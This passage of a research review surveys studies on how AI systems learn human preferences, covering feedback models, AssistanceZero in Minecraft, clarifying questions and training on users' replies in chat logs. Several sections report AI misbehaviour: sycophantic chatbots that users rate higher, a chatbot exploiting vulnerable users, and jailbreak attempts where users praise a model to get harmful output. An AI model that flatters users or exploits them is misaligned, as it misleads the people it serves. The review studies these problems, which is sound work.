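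### Changing people's answers to fit the model

A designer whose feedback model doesn't fit people can improve the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the reverse, and changed how people answered so that they would fit the model. They used the same van game and compared each group with a control group:

1. In the first experiment, about 40 people per group saw each clip's reward or regret on the screen. Nobody told them to use it.
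2. In the second, 10 people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it. In a follow-up, other participants had the same training but then judged clips from a different game, with a spaceship.
3. In the third, 9 people per group saw a reworded question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for reward sums, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

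The table shows the share of choices that agreed with each rule, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to influence.

| Experiment | Reward-sum rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, different game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Reworded question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

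In every control group, people's preferences matched regret better than reward sums, which supports the 2022 result with new participants. This also left less room to push people towards regret. Participants trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on reward sums, so their training may have failed to carry over to the spaceship game because it was tiring.

Rewording the question takes the least effort of these methods, but its effects are the hardest to predict. In another follow-up, the van could enter tunnels that sent it to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad result. Asking about "better decision-making" there lowered agreement with the regret rule from 66% to 61%, although this could have been chance. The researchers wrote another question to make people consider where the van ended up, but it moved choices significantly towards the regret rule.

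Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods don't change a person's reward function, only how the person expresses it. In most of the experiments, the learner found near-optimal behaviour more often from the influenced choices than from the control group's. The clearest exception was training people to use reward sums in the van game. The participants followed the rule, but the learner did badly, at least partly because the clips again left the zero point undetermined.

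Whether such training clarifies preferences or distorts them depends on the rule. Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the regret rule and 4.2 for the reward-sum rule. The regret group seems mostly to have learned to do more carefully what they would have done anyway, while the reward-sum group often chose a clip that they didn't think was better. That does no harm if the learning algorithm treats the answers as judgments about reward collected so far, but it would if a developer later treated them as people's overall opinion.

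The experiments can't show whether training would distort people's own wishes, because the true reward function was a price list that participants had just learned. Real wishes come with no such list to check feedback against, and people who have learned to judge answers by a rule may stop reporting whatever the rule leaves out. People also adjust their feedback without training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and others in which annotators who believed they were teaching an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to instil a norm they approved of. Developers can train paid annotators, but they have little chance to train a user who gives feedback by deleting a paragraph.

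### Eight models of a Minecraft player

*AssistanceZero* tests feedback models on a much larger task, in which the person gives no ratings and the assistant has to learn from what they do. The player builds a house in the video game Minecraft, within a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the player can see a transparent blueprint of the house. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point and each wrong one loses one point, whether the player or the assistant makes it. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

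The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training almost everything the assistant built was wrong, so it learned to build next to nothing. Even with several modifications, it completed only 7% of the house. The researchers' own algorithm separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do:

1. A neural network examines both players' moves so far and estimates which type of block belongs in each position.
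2. The same network predicts the person's next move.
3. A search tries out possible sequences of moves by the assistant. It draws the person's moves from the network's predictions and scores each step by its average reward over the houses that seem likely.
4. After each batch of games, the network learns to choose moves as the search did. It also learns to predict the actual house and the person's actual moves more accurately.

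This method extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, to a game where the goal is hidden. Working with a simulated player, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the player's placements and removals from about 200 to 158.

Training takes far more games than people could play, so the assistant needs a simulated partner. The researchers compared eight. Two were reward maximisers: a PPO player with added randomness, which approximates a Boltzmann-rational person, and an AlphaZero player. Three imitated people, using recordings of 18 sessions in which five participants built houses. Participants worked alone in half the sessions and with an experienced human assistant in the other half. The other three models started from an imitation model's predictions and used search to favour moves that earned more reward. The table gives each model's cross-entropy on the moves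 of people building alone, and how much of a house it completed by itself.

| Model of the person | Cross-entropy | Built after 5 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (PPO) | 12.2 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 6.9 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, sessions alone | 2.1 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, sessions with an assistant | 2.1 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.9 | 17% | 71% |
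| Imitation plus search, sessions alone | 2.2 | 40% | 82% |
| Imitation plus search, sessions with an assistant | 2.3 | 42% | 92% |
| Imitation plus search, all sessions | 2.0 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

A cross-entropy of 1.9 means that the model typically gave the person's actual move a probability of about 15%, which is good when there are thousands of possible moves. At 6.9 the typical probability is 0.1%, and at 12.2 it is about 1 in 200,000. Cross-entropy heavily penalises a model that gives an actual move almost no probability, so a lower β would probably have improved the reward maximisers' scores. But they also built too fast, almost finishing the house in the time people took to build less than half of it.

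The imitation models, by contrast, predicted single moves best but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. Adding the search made their predictions slightly worse but brought their building speed close to that of real people. The best imitation model's predictions also got worse when the researchers removed its information about the person's previous move, with cross-entropy rising from 1.9 to 2.4. People evidently continue what they have started, whereas a standard Boltzmann model predicts moves only from the current state of the house and the goal.

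When the researchers paired each assistant with all the simulated players, the assistants that had trained with imitation-plus-search players were the most helpful overall, and those that had trained with reward maximisers were the least helpful.

They then tested one assistant, which had trained with the last of the eight models, with 16 participants. Each participant built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four, in random order, were alone, with this assistant, with a baseline assistant and with a human expert. Participants didn't know which partner they had. The baseline had first learned to predict building moves without seeing the blueprint, and then to imitate the human assistant from the recordings.

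| Partner | Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero assistant | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

The margins of error were between 0.3 and 0.5. Participants needed to place and remove significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone, and they liked how it learned from corrections. If the assistant had built the walls too high and a participant removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

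The study shows that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for a goal too complicated to list, but its comparison with other methods is limited. The baseline was weak because it had only nine recorded sessions of human assistance to imitate. The researchers didn't compare their assistant with one trained by RLHF, because they thought people would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. Real people also didn't play with assistants trained on the other seven models of the person, so the evidence that a better model makes a better assistant comes from simulation. Every participant also had a fixed blueprint, which few people have when they ask for help with a report.

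### What people write when they teach

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people write whatever they liked, whereas much earlier work on learning from language assumed that people would give commands. They recruited 104 pairs to play ten rounds of a game in which a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes without knowing what the shapes were worth. A teacher who knew the values watched for eight seconds and then sent messages.

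Teachers judged what the learner had done ("good job") in 63% of rounds and described what was valuable ("yellow is bad") in 34%. They said what the learner should have done ("top left would have been better") in only 6%. A round could include more than one kind of feedback. Teachers relied more on descriptions at first and moved towards praise as the learner improved.

To learn from all three kinds, Sumers and colleagues assume that

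sentiment = f · w + noise

where w lists the value of each kind of object and f marks the objects that the message is about. "Good job" is about everything the learner has just collected, so the credit is spread over all of it. "Yellow is bad" is about yellow objects, whatever the learner did. Descriptions therefore avoid part of the problem with the virtual dog, because their meaning doesn't depend on how well the learner was doing before.

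The researchers built three artificial learners. The literal one applied the formula to the words as written. The pragmatic one also treated the mere mention of something ("pink circles") as a recommendation, and anything the teacher left out as probably not worth collecting. The third was a neural network trained on the earlier games. Another 148 people each taught one of the three.

| Learner | Average share of the highest possible score |
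|---|---|
| Literal | 35% |
| Neural network | 35% |
| Pragmatic | 43% |
| Human (from the first experiment) | 44% |

The two extra assumptions raised the program's score by about 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 13), bringing it close to the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. When Sumers and colleagues gave the pragmatic learner only one kind of message from the first experiment, it scored 58% with descriptions, 50% with praise and criticism, and 32% with instructions.

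The assumption about silence suits a game with nine kinds of object and a teacher who wants to be brief. It would be risky for a writing assistant, because a user who comments only on a report's tone still wants the figures to be right. A current language model could interpret the teachers' messages far better than the word lists that Sumers and colleagues used, but it would still need an assumption about what people leave unsaid.

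More recently, *AssistanceZero* proposed treating a whole conversation as an assistance game. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The paper only outlines this idea, and its Minecraft results suggest that the approach would depend heavily on how closely the simulated user resembled real users.

### Ratings of flattering answers

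In the studies described so far, people mostly tried to give feedback that would help reach a known goal. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel has no score to maximise, and may rate an answer highly because it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people advised by a sycophantic model with people advised by a non-sycophantic one. In two studies, those advised by the sycophantic model rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict.

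Under a standard feedback model, the higher ratings would count as evidence that flattering answers serve people better. Sometimes they do, since a person who is in the right may have nothing to repair. But the effect appeared across a broad population, whereas in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to exploit a small vulnerable minority. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct an error that most raters share.

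An exploratory analysis suggests one reason why participants were less willing to reconcile. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, significantly less often. A user who reads such an answer may not notice what is missing. Developers could ask raters whether an answer was fair to the other person, as well as how good it was. It would be worth testing such a question first, because rewording had small effects in the van experiments, and not always the intended ones.

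## Trials of assistants that ask questions

An assistant that can ask questions can choose what evidence to gather instead of waiting for feedback. This helps only if people can answer the questions and their answers would change what the assistant does.

### Choosing a question

One common rule is to ask the question with the highest *expected information gain*, meaning the one whose answer should most reduce the assistant's uncertainty about what the person wants. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

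H(r) = −Σ P(r) × log₂ P(r), summed over the candidate reward functions r

The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer a:

gain(q) = H(r) − Σ P(a | q) × H(r | a, q), summed over the possible answers

The feedback model supplies the probability of each answer, so the ranking of questions depends on it.

Suppose someone asks a coding assistant for an app that stores recipes. They may want it for themselves, for a small club or for the public. The assistant assigns these uses equal probability, so its uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A different database suits each use. The assistant can ask which of the three databases the user wants, or whether anyone else will use the app.

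If users always answer correctly, the first question removes all 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The second does so only if the answer is no. Two times out of three the answer is yes, which leaves 1 bit, so the average gain is 1.58 − 2/3, or 0.92 bits. But a beginner might pick the right database only half the time and each wrong one a quarter of the time, while answering the second question correctly 95% of the time.

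| Question | Gain if answers are always right | Gain with a beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Which database do you want? | 1.58 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Will anyone else use the app? | 0.92 bits | 0.65 bits |

An assistant that assumed users always answer correctly would ask the beginner about databases, treat the reply as certain, and build the wrong app half the time.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use an equivalent formula that explains the reversal:

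gain(q) = H(a | q) − Σ P(r) × H(a | r, q), summed over the candidate reward functions

The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew what the person wanted. For the beginner's choice of database, the two terms are 1.58 and 1.5 bits, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the beginner's guessing.

An older method, volume removal, does not make this distinction. To learn how fast it should move, a robot using this method might ask whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a choice between two identical movements scores at least as high as any other question by the method's own measure. They compared volume removal with information gain with 15 people in simulations and 12 people using a real robot. Participants found the questions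 chosen by information gain significantly easier. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

Bıyık and colleagues also give each question a penalty, and prove that the assistant should stop when no remaining question's information gain exceeds its penalty. But information gain doesn't measure whether the answer would change what the assistant does. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, therefore value a question by how much the assistant can expect it to improve the result, as in an assistance game.

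### Asking about what the person neglected to teach

Earlier feedback can show an assistant what to ask about. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot may then infer that distance from people doesn't matter, and will need several questions to correct this error.

The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) corrects the robot's estimates before the robot asks its first question. It sorts the task's features into three groups. It keeps the estimates for features the person taught well, discards them for features the person neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features have almost no effect on the reward. When the robot then chooses questions by information gain, it favours pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features.

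In simulation, this did 13% better than standard question selection after five questions and 11% better after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions. Merker and colleagues then tested the corrected starting belief and an explanation that named the feature the robot was unsure about, separately and together, with 12 people. Each significantly improved what the robot learned, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. However, the researchers told the robot which features had been neglected and told participants what to want. In simulation, a robot that wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

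With explanations, the feedback model also includes the assumption that the person considers only the named feature when answering. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first but then made the results worse, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. Participants found questions with explanations easier to answer, but one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

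### Preference interviews

Language models can ask about anything a person can put into words. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes on one of three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. They told GPT-4 to ask questions that were informative and easy to answer, instead of calculating information gain. Some interviews used open questions, some used yes-or-no questions, and some presented examples for the person to judge. Other participants described their preferences in writing or labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

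The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of topic and method. Interviews improved GPT-4's predictions on all three topics, although for email addresses the improvement was significant only with interviews based on examples. Interviews led to better predictions than written descriptions did in 6 of 10 comparisons, and participants found them no more mentally demanding. The groups were too small to settle many of the comparisons between methods.

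### Why rating single replies discourages questions

GPT-4 asked questions in that study because it was instructed to. Ordinary RLHF gives a model little reason to do so. *STaR-GATE* (2024) cites evidence that RLHF is associated with fewer follow-up questions. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that the cause is how developers collect ratings. Annotators usually compare single replies, and a confident answer looks more complete than a question, even if it relies on a guess about what the user meant.

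Suppose 60% of the people who ask when the football season starts mean American football, and the rest mean soccer. A reply about American football satisfies 60%, while a question about which sport they mean satisfies nobody yet. If the assistant can answer correctly once it knows the sport, asking eventually satisfies everyone. An annotator can give the question credit for this only after seeing the user's reply and the assistant's answer.

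Zhang and colleagues therefore have annotators answer the assistant's question and then judge its final answer. Their method ranks each first reply by the share of annotators who end up with the answer they expected, and breaks ties in favour of answering directly. They tested it with simulated annotators on questions that people had typed into Google. The method raised a combined measure of answer accuracy and completeness by 4 to 5% compared with standard ratings. A model trained this way was also 3% more accurate at judging when to ask.

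Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend this to longer conversations. Their reward for a reply m is

reward(m) = the average of R(conversation so far + m + later turns)

where R scores the whole conversation. It adds a measure of success at the task to a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. Another language model plays the user, who has a goal that the assistant can't see, and generates several possible continuations.

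In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code straight away, but the code also removes common words, which the user didn't want. The other reply asks about the user's requirements. A language model that rated only how helpful each reply looked gave the code a higher score. Both replies scored zero on immediate success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When Wu and colleagues simulated two or three more turns of conversation, the question scored much higher because it led to correct code.

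This removes the penalty for asking but makes training depend on the simulated user. If that user always knows what they want and answers clearly, the assistant may learn to ask questions that real people can't answer.

### Trials with users

Wu and colleagues tested the trained assistant with 201 people, who wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person used one of three assistants: the original small model (Llama-3.1-8B), the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained version. Compared with the original, the trained version increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People also spent 15.6% less time with it than with the instructed version, which one participant said asked the same questions "over and over". Some users of the trained version also complained that they had to repeat themselves. Everyone had to exchange at least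 eight messages with their assistant, which probably favoured one that made good use of a long conversation. Participants rated their own documents, so the results don't show whether other readers would have found them better.

On a separate test, the trained model asked a question for 53% of ambiguous requests, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it answered only 72% of clear requests directly, while GPT-4o answered 96%. Its training had made it more likely to ask questions even when they were unnecessary.

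Pranav and colleagues made the hidden information easier to measure. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewarded a small model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 28% to 78%. When it couldn't ask any questions, training made no significant difference, so the model had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

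In the preregistered trial that followed, 76 people completed 456 rounds. In each round, they saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered questions for as long as they wanted.

| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |

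Questions from both versions led to images closer to the photograph than the first request alone would have produced. The improvement was small in both cases, but about twice as large with the trained model. Participants answered fewer but longer questions, so counting questions would overstate how much effort they saved. Participants could also keep checking the photograph, whereas someone asking for an original illustration may have no such image in mind.

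These language-model trials since 2025 used small models, so they provide little evidence about how well the leading assistants choose questions. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that one of those assistants, its coding agent Claude Code, stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), which compares it with a research tool, describes Claude Code's clarifying questions as sporadic. Both can be true because people seldom interrupt the agent. Neither finding shows whether the questions improved the work.

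### How a question changes what people notice

Most of these trials measured whether questions improved the result. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions also affect how carefully people check the result. In the study, 180 people did everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. The researchers had prepared all the assistant's answers in advance, and two-thirds of these answers broke one of the task's stated requirements. For example, an answer might recommend a lock that the user could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would arrive after the deadline.

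| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions helped, since participants asked for fewer changes to suit their preferences. But participants also accepted more faulty answers, especially when the fault was in a part of the task the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of those answers, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a question can make people feel the assistant has dealt with the topic. People may also have checked less because the answer reflected the choice they had just made, and the study can't separate these explanations.

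Asking questions therefore affects the evidence the assistant receives afterwards. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be correct or faulty. By these figures, if the assistant asked nothing, a user's acceptance raises the probability that the answer is correct to 61%. If the assistant asked questions, acceptance raises that probability to 64% when any fault would be in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, but only to 56% when any fault would be in a part it had asked about. A developer who compared only acceptance rates would overestimate how much the questions had improved the answers. Zheng and colleagues recommend that assistants check their work more carefully on the topics they have asked about.

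### Answers that people make up on the spot

Asking a question is much gentler than the deliberate failures that could expose a user's biases, but it can still influence the answer. An assistant that asks whether a letter should be formal or friendly suggests that tone matters and that these are the only choices. Li and colleagues tested for this influence by comparing how people judged the test cases after an interview and after writing a description. They found no difference between the groups. This suggests that the interviews did not cause a large shift in one direction, but the comparison would miss changes that cancelled out across people.

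People may also answer confidently before they have a settled preference. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". An assistant applying the stated rule would have rejected an address the participant considered valid. On this topic, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with written descriptions than with no information about the person, although the difference could have been due to chance.

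A made-up answer does little harm if the user doesn't mind either way, but more if they would care once they saw the result, because the assistant may treat the matter as closed. Letting users say that two choices are about equal can help, and doing so consistently reduced wrong answers in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations. Showing people specific cases may also work better than asking for a general rule. That could explain why only the interviews that presented examples significantly improved GPT-4's predictions for email addresses.

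## Conversation logs: users' replies as training data

Users also tell an assistant what they want, without being asked, when they reply to its answers. If a user asks "Could you label the y-axis?" after the assistant makes a chart, the request is implicit feedback that the chart fell short. Developers have far more replies like this than thumbs ratings. Because a language model can use the wording of a reply, training on replies doesn't require assuming that feedback reveals only approval or disapproval. It does require other assumptions, which depend on the training method.

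### What users say back

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who used OpenAI's models free of charge in exchange for sharing their conversations, mostly about everyday tasks. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where people go to test chatbots. The researchers adopted five categories of feedback from earlier work:

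1. Praise, such as "Great job!"
2. Rephrasing, where the user makes the same request in other words.
3. Pointing out a mistake without correcting it.
4. Pointing out a mistake and explaining how to correct it.
5. Asking for something that was missing from the answer.

All but the first count as negative feedback. The researchers labelled every user message after the opening one in 109 conversations, then dropped one conversation because its labels were faulty. The table shows how many messages contained feedback.

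| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Praise was rare. The LMSYS figures are probably higher than a random sample would give, because those conversations came from an earlier study that picked out examples of feedback. The fifth category is also broad, since a user who asks for more detail may have been happy with the first answer.

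In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages from WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Users tried again with some feedback in another 27%, tried again without any in 5%, and gave praise in only 1%. After the fifth turn, users tried again with feedback in 83% of messages.

Recognising feedback is harder than it looks from these figures. Two members of Liu and colleagues' team independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which category it belonged to. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did far worse. It correctly judged whether a message contained feedback only 42% of the time, and it found 36% of the messages that did. Always answering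 "yes" would have been right 67% of the time. A current model would probably do better. But Liu and colleagues used automatic labels to select data for their training experiments, so some of the "complaints" in that data were probably ordinary messages.

### Why praise misleads

One way to use replies is to train a chatbot to give more of the answers that users praise. To find out what that would encourage, Liu and colleagues compared requests that led to praise with requests that led to complaints and with random ones, using 1,000 of each from each collection. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic in both collections. In LMSYS they were also the lowest in quality, meeting on average 18% of seven criteria, such as being specific, compared with 31% for random requests. Many were jailbreak attempts, in which users praised the chatbot to encourage it to do something harmful.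 In WildChat, requests that led to praise were of slightly higher quality than average, perhaps because users appreciated good answers to difficult questions.

When a user praises an assistant during a jailbreak, the praise may accurately reflect what the user wants, but that doesn't mean the developer should want the assistant to do what the user wants. The user also has a reason to write "great job" whatever they think of the answer, because they hope to influence the next one.

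Refusals made up less than 3% of the chatbots' answers in every group, so users were mostly complaining about poor answers rather than refusals.

### Counting complaints or acting on them

The simplest training method uses only whether a reply was positive or negative. An algorithm called KTO makes answers that drew praise more likely and answers that drew complaints less likely. It doesn't distinguish between "this is wrong" and "could you add a map?", and it relies on the assumption that each reply judges the answer just before it.

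Liu and colleagues also tried to use what the complaint said:

1. They gave GPT-4o-mini the request, the original answer and the complaint, and had it write an improved answer.
2. They trained a smaller model to give the improved answer to the original request, without seeing the complaint.

GPT-4o-mini was stronger than most of the chatbots in the logs, so training on its answers might help even if the complaints were useless. The researchers therefore also trained models on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch, either to the same requests or to random ones. GPT-4 scored the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer, more detailed requests from real users. The table shows the scores for two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, trained on WildChat.

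| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Polarity only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| From scratch, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Improved using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench. On WildBench, using it gave worse results than ignoring it, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. The pattern was similar with LMSYS conversations, except that using the complaints didn't help Mistral on MT-Bench either.

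When a reward model saw only the original request from WildChat, it preferred the improved answer to the one written from scratch 9% of the time. When it also saw the user's complaint, this rose to 44%. Many complaints apparently add information that was missing from the request, whereas the method assumes they show what the assistant should have done with the information it had. If a user asks about houses and then explains that they meant apartments, training a model to answer the first message with a list of apartments teaches it to guess when it would do better to ask. Liu and colleagues suggest that looking for unspoken wishes is particularly harmful on WildBench, where the requests already state clearly what the user wants.

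### Rewriting answers for a particular user

Jin and colleagues, at Meta, used replies to learn what individual users like. Their first method has four steps:

1. A language model summarises each user's preferences from their past conversations.
2. When a user tries again with feedback, the model being trained (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) rewrites the unsatisfactory answer to take the feedback into account.
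3. A reward model that has read the summary scores both versions. The researchers discard the rewrite if it scores below the original, and also remove low-quality examples.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely for that user.

Their second method doesn't need a reply. The model writes 64 answers to a request, the same kind of reward model picks the best and worst for that user, and DPO trains the model on the pair. This assumes that a short summary is enough to predict what someone will want from their next request.

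The researchers tested the models on held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 read each user's history and judged, as that user might, whether the new answer was better than ChatGPT's original one. The researchers also used two general tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers without considering any particular user.

| Training | Judged as the user would | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
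|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites that use the reply | 52.0% | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model without the summary | 47.9% | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with the summary | 51.3% | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Most of the improvement came from training on better answers in general. Using the user's reply added almost 6 points when o3 judged as the user would, but about 1 point or less on the general tests. Ten people compared answers and preferred the trained models' to the original Llama's about 73% of the time, but they were judging other people's conversations. Both the training and the o3 judgments relied on a language model's reading of each user's history, so the same mistake about a user in both could have raised the score.

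The complaints in WildChat were about ChatGPT's answers. To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues replaced those answers with ones that Llama wrote to fit the surrounding conversation. The method therefore assumes that a complaint about ChatGPT's answer applies equally well to Llama's.

They also created conversations about math in which a simulated user pointed out which step was wrong but didn't correct it. Training on these conversations raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated user's comments were based on people's careful labels of each step, whereas real users may overlook an error or object to a correct step.

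### Rereading the answer after the reply

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid writing new answers altogether. Their method, SDPO, has a model reread the old answer with the user's next message as a hint. For each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates

advantage = ln(probability of the token with the hint / probability without it)

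Training then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to "Is water wet?", the assistant writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. If the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 50% to 5%, that word's advantage is ln(0.1), or −2.3, and the model learns to leave the word out. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from the reply.

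The method assumes that the assistant's original response should have been the one it would write after seeing the user's reply. This is right when the reply points out an instruction the assistant missed, but not when it adds information the assistant didn't have, such as that the user meant apartments.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also connect the method to the standard feedback model. They assume that users choose their next message in a Boltzmann-rational way, and that the model with the hint acts like a Bayesian reasoner working out which answer the user was responding to. The average advantage of a whole answer is then

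average advantage = average reward − ln Z

where Z is the average of exp(reward) over the replies that users might typically send. They present this as an intuition under idealised assumptions, and it shouldn't carry more weight than that. Z depends on the answer, so an answer worth 10 to the user whatever they say next has an advantage of 10 − 10 = 0. A true Bayesian would also take the complaint about yes or no as a sign that the assistant had written too much, so the complaint would make the wordy answer more probable. SDPO appears to work because language models treat the hint as an instruction.

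The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. The training required no stronger teacher model and no reward model. The gains were modest. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and by between 0.8 and 2.5 points on four other measures. When trained on randomly selected conversations instead, it gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on difficult coding and mathematics requests.

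The results for personalisation are stronger. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a trained Qwen3-4B beat the original more than 85% of the time. But the same language model played both the user and the judge, and it was told to comment only on the preferences in its profile, so its feedback was more focused than most real users' would be. The researchers also warn that SDPO cannot tell a helpful correction from a user's attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

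### Learning mainly from complaints

Since complaints are more common than praise, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, built a method around them. In the 88,920 WildChat conversations they used, about 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction, according to labels from GPT-4. In 491 cases a dissatisfied user became satisfied after a revision, and the researchers first trained on these pairs of answers. They then repeated three steps:

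1. Take an answer that a user complained about.
2. Have the current model write a new answer, with the complaint and an instruction to improve as guidance.
3. Use DPO to make the new answer more likely than the old one.

Nobody checks whether the new answer is better than the old one. It's reasonable to assume it is when a newer model is replacing an older ChatGPT's answers, but this would be riskier if the old answers came from an equally good model.

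After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but the gain was 3 points after correcting for answer length. One baseline, SPIN, instead used logged answers that had satisfied users as good examples and the model's own answers as bad ones. Training with SPIN lowered the model's WildBench score to 37.9, probably because it trained a newer model to imitate older ones.

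It is less clear how much the complaints themselves contributed. Writing the new answers without seeing the complaint gave nearly the same WildBench score, 51.0. Wang and colleagues also applied DRIFT to a dataset with no user complaints, in which GPT-4 had rated the answers. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 50.3 this way, and a 14-billion-parameter model reached 59.3, slightly higher than the 58.3 it reached with real complaints. A further test would be to use logged answers that drew no complaint as the bad examples. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from moving away from an older model's style, regardless of what users thought of it.

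### Credit for an agent's earlier steps

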